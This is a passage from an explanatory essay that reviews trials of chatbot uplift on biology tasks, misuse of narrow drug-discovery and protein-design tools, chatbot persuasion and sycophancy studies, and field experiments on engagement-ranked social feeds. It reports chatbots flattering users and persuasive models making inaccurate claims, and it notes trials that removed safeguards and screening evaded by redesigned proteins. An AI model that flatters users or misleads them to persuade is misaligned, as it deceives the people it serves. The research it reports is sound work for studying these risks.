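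The comparison also changes breadth and agency at the same time. Sytsma describes Tool World as having many narrow systems, while Agent World has general ones. We therefore can't tell from the model how much of the extra growth comes from letting systems act and how much from giving them wider knowledge. An economy with very capable general oracles, which is what Bengio and colleagues want, would fall between the two worlds.

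### When feeds gain breadth

Chatbots were broad before they became agentic, but recommender systems may be gaining agency first. YouTube's switch to reinforcement learning, which Gwern mentions, made its recommender more agentic but not much broader. Language models could make recommenders broader. In October 2025, Elon Musk said that Grok, his company xAI's language model, would read every post on the social network X and match posts to users.

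A feed of this kind would have a $P$ that covered most subjects as well as a sharp $U$. It could use what people have written about habit, boredom and loneliness to work out what would keep a particular viewer watching, whereas an ordinary ranker has to learn this from clicks. Its only action would still be to choose posts, so it would have few ways to resist an operator who wanted to change it. It would have more if the company also let it write the posts, send messages to users or adjust its own code.

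## Trials of general chatbots with human participants

Researchers have used volunteers to test how much chatbots help people with dangerous tasks and how much they influence their users. The trials on dangerous tasks are mostly about biology, where AI companies and governments worry that a model could pass on skills that used to take years of training.

### How uplift trials work

A chatbot that recites a dangerous fact makes nobody more dangerous if a search engine would have turned up the same fact. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources such as web search. They recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly split them into two groups. Everyone gets the same task, the same amount of time and ordinary internet access, but only one group gets the AI system. Ideally, the people who mark the results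 don't know which group each one came from. If a share $p_{\text{AI}}$ of people succeed with the AI system and a share $p_{\text{web}}$ succeed without it, then

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{web}}}$$

An uplift ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, so the ratio means little without the two rates.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute task, such as exam questions, a written plan, or harmless laboratory work that requires some of the same skills. In many trials, they also remove the model's safeguards to measure how much its knowledge helps, because a determined attacker might get around the safeguards or run a model that has none.

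### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the web.

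Participants worked on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was practice in accurate measurement, and later ones included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind that doctors use in gene therapy. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance, which was the share of people who completed the three central tasks.

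| Outcome | AI models and web | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The uplift on the main measure was 0.79, so the group with AI did slightly worse. But there were so few successes that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.2. Only the difference in the table's last row is statistically significant by the usual standard. It is one of many comparisons and leaves out people who dropped out, so it is fairly weak evidence.

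The AI group did better more consistently on measures of partial progress. Its members succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because so few people finished, they pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do at the start. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, there is about an 85% chance that AI helps at all, and it is unlikely to make success much more than 2.6 times as likely.

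The participants' records suggest that people with AI were held back partly by the models' errors. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but were often wrong when a task called for exact genetic sequences and specific materials. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but asked for the right ones no more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful handling looks like. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

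### Why the result does not settle the matter

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed an effect even if the models were quite useful. A panel of biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them.

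The models are also out of date. For most of the trial, the best ones participants had were those available in June 2025, which they used through ordinary chat windows. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case for newer models, or for systems that combine a model with specialized laboratory software. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

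Novices are probably the users least able to notice when a model is wrong or to ask a good follow-up question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes several kinds of attacker for this reason. People acting alone gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack the skill to carry out the work. An organized group can make better use of the same information by dividing the work among people with different skills. A state programme may get a smaller relative uplift because it already has experts, but even a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms because it has its own laboratories and data.

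In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants worked openly, with a free laboratory, materials and weeks of paid time, and they did the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to arrange the laboratory, materials and time without attracting attention, and do the tasks as one continuous project. Even a clearly positive result would therefore not have shown that a novice with a chatbot can make a weapon.

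Earlier laboratory trials were too small to add much evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure with or without AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies and lists this pilot as having five people in each group and a trend in favour of AI. It also lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift.

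### Exam questions and written plans

The effects are much larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's main figure, an uplift of 4.16, is an odds ratio; the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5.

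Novices with AI beat experts who had only the web on three of the four benchmarks where the two groups could be compared. The comparison is loose because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. AI made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, a virology design problem for which Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key research paper. Much of AI's help on the other benchmarks may therefore have been in finding the right source, although a mistake in the virology task's instructions makes it hard to be sure.

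On most benchmarks the best AI model did better alone than novices did with AI. This hardly limits the danger for tasks done on a computer, because the user can copy the model's answer. But a user in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand, which probably explains much of the gap between the results of this study and those of the laboratory trial.

About 90% of the participants with AI didn't mention any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered them. However, this figure doesn't measure whether the models would answer every dangerous request.

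#### What developers report

AI companies publish some of their trials in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reviews seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published one on GPT-4 the year before. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Some groups used a version of Claude without safeguards, and others worked without Claude. Deloitte, an outside firm, graded the plans. The uplift was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. In groups this small, one or two unusually able people can change the result a lot, and a better plan might still not work.

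Anthropic has since tested newer models with PhD-level biologists. *Section 2*, a set of published notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the average number of critical failures in participants' plans for a virology task: 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The models' help had clearly improved, though not with every release.

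By June 2026 Anthropic was less sure that its models were safe in this respect. Its *System Card* (2026) covers two related models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the summary, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. It says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models, and thinks that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, Fable 5 could also give a malicious actor help available nowhere else.

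These statements deserve some weight because a company has commercial reasons to play down such dangers. But they are the developer's own judgements, and the human evidence behind them may be limited. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, points out that the company's tests with people may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three on chemical weapons.

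Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer trial, which was instead meant to estimate how much danger releasing its Beam model would add when another company's model, Kimi K3, was already available. Reflection gave Beam to ten novices and Kimi K3 to ten others, and asked them to spend five hours planning how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero on a list of 14 things that a workable plan needs. Reflection acknowledges that the difference between the models was not statistically significant. The trial also had no group that used only the web, so it can't show whether either model was better than a search engine.

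These trials differ in their tasks, participants and marking, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing their estimates directly. The drop in uplift from 4.16 on exam questions to 1.42 in a laboratory doesn't measure how much physical work matters, because almost everything else about the two studies also differed. But no trial has shown novices completing anything close to a weapon with a chatbot's help, and the evidence of danger is stronger for people who already have training and resources.

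### Misuse of narrow tools

General models know about dangerous biology because they know about nearly everything. According to Anthropic, the text they learn from includes scientific papers, textbooks, financial models and fan fiction. But an experiment from 2022 shows that a system can be open to misuse even if it knows only one subject.

Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described the experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their software proposes new molecules and scores them, rewarding a predicted effect on the body and penalizing predicted toxicity. They changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the software listed about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and unfamiliar molecules it predicted to be more toxic. The researchers made none of these molecules,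 and some of the predictions may well be wrong.

The software was a very narrow optimizer, like a feed, but the people running it deliberately chose a harmful measure to see what would happen. This gives some experimental support, at least for the design stage, to Transformer's claim that an ill-intentioned expert needs only a narrow model.

Protein-design tools raise a similar concern. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order matches something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that existing screening software missed many of the new versions. The main practical result was updated software that caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The study was done entirely on computers, so it doesn't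 show that the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

#### New users and better experts

A system's breadth might still affect who can misuse it. A molecule generator returns a list of chemical structures, and only a chemist would know which ones to take seriously or how to make them. A chatbot can explain each step in plain language and answer questions about it. On this view, broad systems enable new attackers, while narrow tools make existing experts more effective.

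Written tests in which novices using AI outscored experts support the first half of this claim, but laboratory trials do not yet. The second half is too simple, because experts gain from general models too. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving half of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 and of the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant, but nothing in the results suggests that novices gain more. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 also concerns well-resourced attackers, not beginners.

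The distinction between broad models and narrow tools is also becoming less clear. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology and drug discovery, by further training its general model GPT-5.5, and the two have about the same abilities outside biology. OpenAI offers it only to vetted organizations. A general model that can run software could also operate a molecule generator for a novice who doesn't understand the output, and then explain the results. None of these trials tested that combination.

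### How well chatbots persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how far chatbots could change the political views of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated their agreement again. To measure the model's effect, the researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

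One version of GPT-4o moved people by nearly 12 points on average. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. When the researchers contacted people again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. They also compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
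| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Selecting each reply for its predicted effect on belief (open models) | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring added less than many people had feared. The most effective conversations instead contained many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination that Hackenburg and colleagues could identify had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

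The method in the table's third row shows how a chatbot can acquire the weakness of a feed when a narrow optimizer controls a broad system. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. The score ignored accuracy, which fell by about two points among the open models. The method also made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a campaign would not need a leading developer's cooperation.

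Lying itself did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up its evidence, its claims became less accurate but persuaded people no better. The falsehoods elsewhere may have been a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible.

#### Against debaters and canvassers

These results didn't show whether a skilled person could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who had increasing skill, practice and prize money. They included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. They also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

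| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their conversations. They improved slightly, if at all, and still trailed by about 4 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words almost at once, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say rather than from special insight into people.

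In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence. The canvassers were a strong comparison because their firm had raised money for this charity for seven years. Still, giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very easy decision.

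Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also gone after about four and a half months. Participants were paid volunteers who texted with a stranger for around 14 minutes, which few people would choose to do with a political campaign. But people already keep returning to chatbots by choice, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

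In the 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly participants felt that the persuader had made things up. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. So users can't be relied on to notice when a persuasive chatbot misleads them, and whether it tells the truth depends largely on the people who build and instruct it.

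#### Ability without a motive

In all these experiments the researchers told the models which side to argue. The results show what a chatbot could do for a campaign, a fraudster or a system with aims of its own, but not that it would try to change the mind of someone who asks it a neutral question. It would do that only if something rewarded influence, such as the scoring rules that can lead an oracle to make self-fulfilling predictions.

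Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research finding that conversations with chatbots can shift people's political views even when nobody has prompted the chatbots to persuade. If training left a model with a political slant, everyone who asked it about politics would encounter the same slant. Even a small effect per conversation could matter, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week.

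### What flattery does to users

Chatbots can influence people without being instructed to, as when they flatter users, which is also called sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied one form of sycophancy, approval of what the user has done. They tested 11 widely used models on requests for personal advice, and the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did.

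Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask if they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases. A model that sides with the user against the voters about half the time is a poor source of outside opinion, even though Reddit voters can be mistaken and Cheng and colleagues note that their human answers probably reflect American norms.

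Two experiments with 1,604 people in total tested how flattering AI responses affect users. In one, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a flattering or a more critical AI response. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be flattering or not. The researchers checked that the flattering version approved of users about as often as commercial models do.

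After the live conversation, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined quarrels were two to three times as large. People stated these intentions right after a conversation, so it isn't clear how many fewer apologies they went on to make. Since both groups talked to a chatbot, the experiment also can't show whether talking to the flattering one left people worse off than talking to no one or to a loyal friend.

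Participants rated the flattering chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. These preferences could create an incentive for flattery, because both reward-based training and a company's wish for returning customers would favour it. Cheng and colleagues did not train any models on their participants' ratings, so their results show this incentive but not whether it makes models more flattering.

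Approval of a reply, like watch time, is an incomplete proxy. It leaves out the other person in a quarrel, who has a stake in the advice but never rates it. The flattering chatbot mentioned that person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view.

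## Field experiments on feeds ranked for engagement

Most experiments that test feeds on real people compare a feed ranked by predicted engagement (such as clicks, replies and viewing time) with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. Nearly all the large ones concern American politics, so we know much more about how feeds affect anger and partisanship than about whether they waste people's time.

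### What engagement ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter a few months before it became X (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The researchers did not change anyone's feed, so they could measure immediate reactions but not lasting effects.

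The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
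| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence on whether engagement is a poor proxy for what users want. Twitter's own randomized tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based algorithm than with the chronological feed. But users preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those the algorithm chose. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so the mismatch was specific to politics.

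Participants had chosen the accounts in their chronological feeds, so those choices alone can't explain why the algorithm's selection contained more anger. But the algorithm had probably influenced whom they followed, and if so, the comparison understates its effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also found that the algorithm favored political posts. They collected the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in the algorithmic and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. The algorithmic feed showed posts from news organizations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. It also showed about 20% more conservative posts but only 3% more liberal ones.

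Facebook's algorithm in 2020 showed people less political content than a chronological feed would have, whereas X's showed more. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved people to a chronological feed. These people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content. Engagement ranking has no single effect on what people see, because companies use different weights and add different rules.

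### Why switching off an algorithm changed few minds

Guess and colleagues ran their experiment on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with the platforms' owner, Meta. They randomly gave some consenting users a chronological feed and left the others with the usual algorithm. According to Tech Policy Press's *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization over political issues. People with that feed spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization.

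Other teams in the same project showed people less from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that neither change shifted attitudes, though people who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news. He suggests that political attitudes are hard to move, and that people who find their feed dull may turn to cable television or internet forums that are just as polarizing. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) quotes a statement by Stroud and Tucker, who led the project, suggesting that a few months may be too short to change attitudes, or that the platforms may already have been around for too long.

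#### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

The usual algorithm changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around that election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues, who had not reported these changes, had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

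If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, then without them the algorithmic feed's share would have been roughly $0.591/0.76 \approx 0.78$ of the chronological feed's, or about 22% lower instead of 41%. This would weaken the finding but not reverse it. The correct adjustment is uncertain because the changes covered only part of the experiment, the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge of election rumours may have hidden some of the drop.

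Courthouse News reported that *Science*, which had published the original study, printed the criticism in 2024 with an editorial and a reply from the original authors. The project's independent observer told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Guess and colleagues had already cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, and Malhotra says the findings apply only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. That limit is fair, but it also means we can learn little from the result about Facebook in an ordinary month.

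The objection is more about the content people saw than about their attitudes. But it means that Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, and switching off a less cautious one might have had a larger effect.

#### Switching an algorithm on

People who switch off an algorithm have usually been using it for years. Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of switching one on. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

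Among those 1,200, people who switched to the algorithm moved in a conservative direction on several issues:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president.

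Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification and feelings about the two parties did not change. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to whom people follow. Users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows many of the accounts it introduced, so their feed changes less than one might expect. The same thing could have happened on Facebook, in which case Guess and colleagues' result would not show that the algorithm had never mattered.

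The other possibility is that the two groups of users were different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

It is also unclear whether optimizing for engagement contributed to the conservative shift. X's algorithm may favour conservative activists because users respond to them, or because of other decisions the company has made. The experiment compares two whole feeds, so it can't separate these explanations.

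### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) kept X's algorithmic feed but changed the position of hostile political posts. Their browser extension intercepted the feed as it loaded and sent it to a language model, which scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. These posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

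The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added more hostile posts to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were unchanged. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

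Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects on warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first group. The effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

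The researchers detected no effect on how long people used X or how often they reposted, and suggest that any real effect would be small. I am more cautious about that conclusion, because people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in their control group.

That drop of more than a third is not statistically significant, but a company that depends on reposts would want a larger study before ruling out a real decline.

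In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This complicates the usual explanation for online hostility, because an algorithm might promote hostility simply by promoting politics. However, X had already selected all these posts partly for their expected engagement, which could hide an advantage for hostile ones.

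### Why the outcomes diverge

| | What people saw | How they felt | What they believed | Time and activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking on Twitter (Milli and colleagues) | Angrier, more partisan tweets | More emotion of every kind; worse opinion of opponents | Not measured | More time, in Twitter's own tests |
| Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | More political and untrustworthy content | No detectable change in polarization | No detectable change | Much less time |
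| Algorithm on, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | More activists, less news | No change in polarization or well-being | More conservative on some issues | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Fewer hostile posts, X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 91% fewer hostile posts | Less anger while scrolling; warmer towards opponents | Not measured | No detectable change |

A ranking rule directly affects what people see and can change this by half or more within a day. Its other effects depend on how people respond. An infuriating post quickly makes people angry, but the anger seems to fade almost as quickly. A feed is only one influence on beliefs, alongside family, television and everything a person has read before. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues move faster than party loyalty, which may take far longer than a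 few weeks to shift.

Time on a platform can change for reasons unrelated to politics. X's algorithm also showed about a fifth more posts from entertainment accounts, and these may keep people scrolling while the political posts make them angry. A feed could then hold someone's attention for longer and worsen their opinion of their neighbours without either effect causing the other.

### Other ways to rank

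#### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from their participants' ratings. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based selection, and made readers happier.

Most of the improvement came from showing people fewer tweets from their political opponents. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards opponents as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal without making the feed more one-sided. Both versions are only reconstructions from a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, and nobody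 used either as a feed.

Milli and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the audit, cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service. This is difficult in practice because users answer few surveys but click constantly, so their preferences are harder to predict than their engagement.

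#### Five rankers tested for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of alternatives to engagement ranking. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers, using one of five rankers assigned at random. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

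| Ranker | Change to the feed | Significant effects of this ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | None on polarization |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults and moral outrage | Polarization down 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | User experience down 0.064 |
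| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value | Less time on X |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | Polarization down 0.044; user experience down 0.068 |

Averaged over all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes and its result was significant only at the 5% level, so the evidence would be stronger if another study replicated it. But the direction matches Piccardi and colleagues' result.

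Diverse Approval is the most direct test of ranking for approval across political divides, and its results were disappointing. The estimated reduction in polarization was too small to distinguish from zero, and people spent less time on X. The differences between the rankers were also small, so these results don't show that Diverse Approval is worse than the others.

On average, people spent slightly less time on the platforms. Use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. If X's own algorithm had already maximized the time people spent there, no change could have increased it. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can't all be at the point where every social benefit means losing business. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on phones.

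Users reported slightly worse experiences on average, mostly because of two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which added posts from accounts that users didn't follow and may have displaced posts they valued. A ranker designed to reduce polarization also maximizes a proxy, and it can worsen outcomes that the proxy leaves out.

Other recent experiments are more encouraging about users' enjoyment. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a field experiment on the social network Bluesky, whose open design gave the researchers full control of the ranking. Their "diversified extremity" ranker gave people a more accurate picture of social norms without making the platform less enjoyable. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an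 experiment by Jason Burton, who also concludes that feeds need not divide or mislead people.

### Years of use, people who post and whole platforms

The longest of these field experiments lasted six months, and most participants had already used social media for years, so none of the experiments can show how growing up with a different feed would have changed someone. This gap is more serious because Gauthier and colleagues' result suggests that a feed may have much of its effect early on, before most studies begin.

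Experiments on a few thousand people also leave almost everyone else's feed alone. Suppose that a new ranking changes some outcome by $a$ for a person who uses it, and by a further $b$ for everyone if the whole platform adopts it. If $T$ is 1 for people with the new ranking and 0 for others, and $s$ is the share of all users who have it, the change in a person's outcome is

$$\Delta Y = aT + bs$$

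The difference between the treatment and control groups is $a$, since $bs$ is the same for both. If the platform gave everyone the new ranking, the change would be $a + b$, but no experiment of this kind measures $b$.

Much of $b$ would come from the people who write posts. Journalists, politicians and influencers learn which posts a feed promotes and write more of them, but they have no reason to adapt to a feed that only a few thousand volunteers use. Stray and colleagues expect $b$ to reinforce the benefits of their rankers, because calmer users would share calmer posts and creators would start writing them. This is plausible but untested, and creators might also learn to imitate the posts that a classifier rates as compassionate. Comparisons with a chronological feed have the same problem. If years of engagement ranking have led people to write angrier posts, the chronological feed contains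 those posts too, and the comparison doesn't measure that part of the harm.

Researchers outside the companies also have limited means of checking. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, note that real-world experiments usually need a platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get. Browser extensions don't need that cooperation, but they can only work with what the platform sends, and a company can change its algorithm during an experiment without telling anyone.

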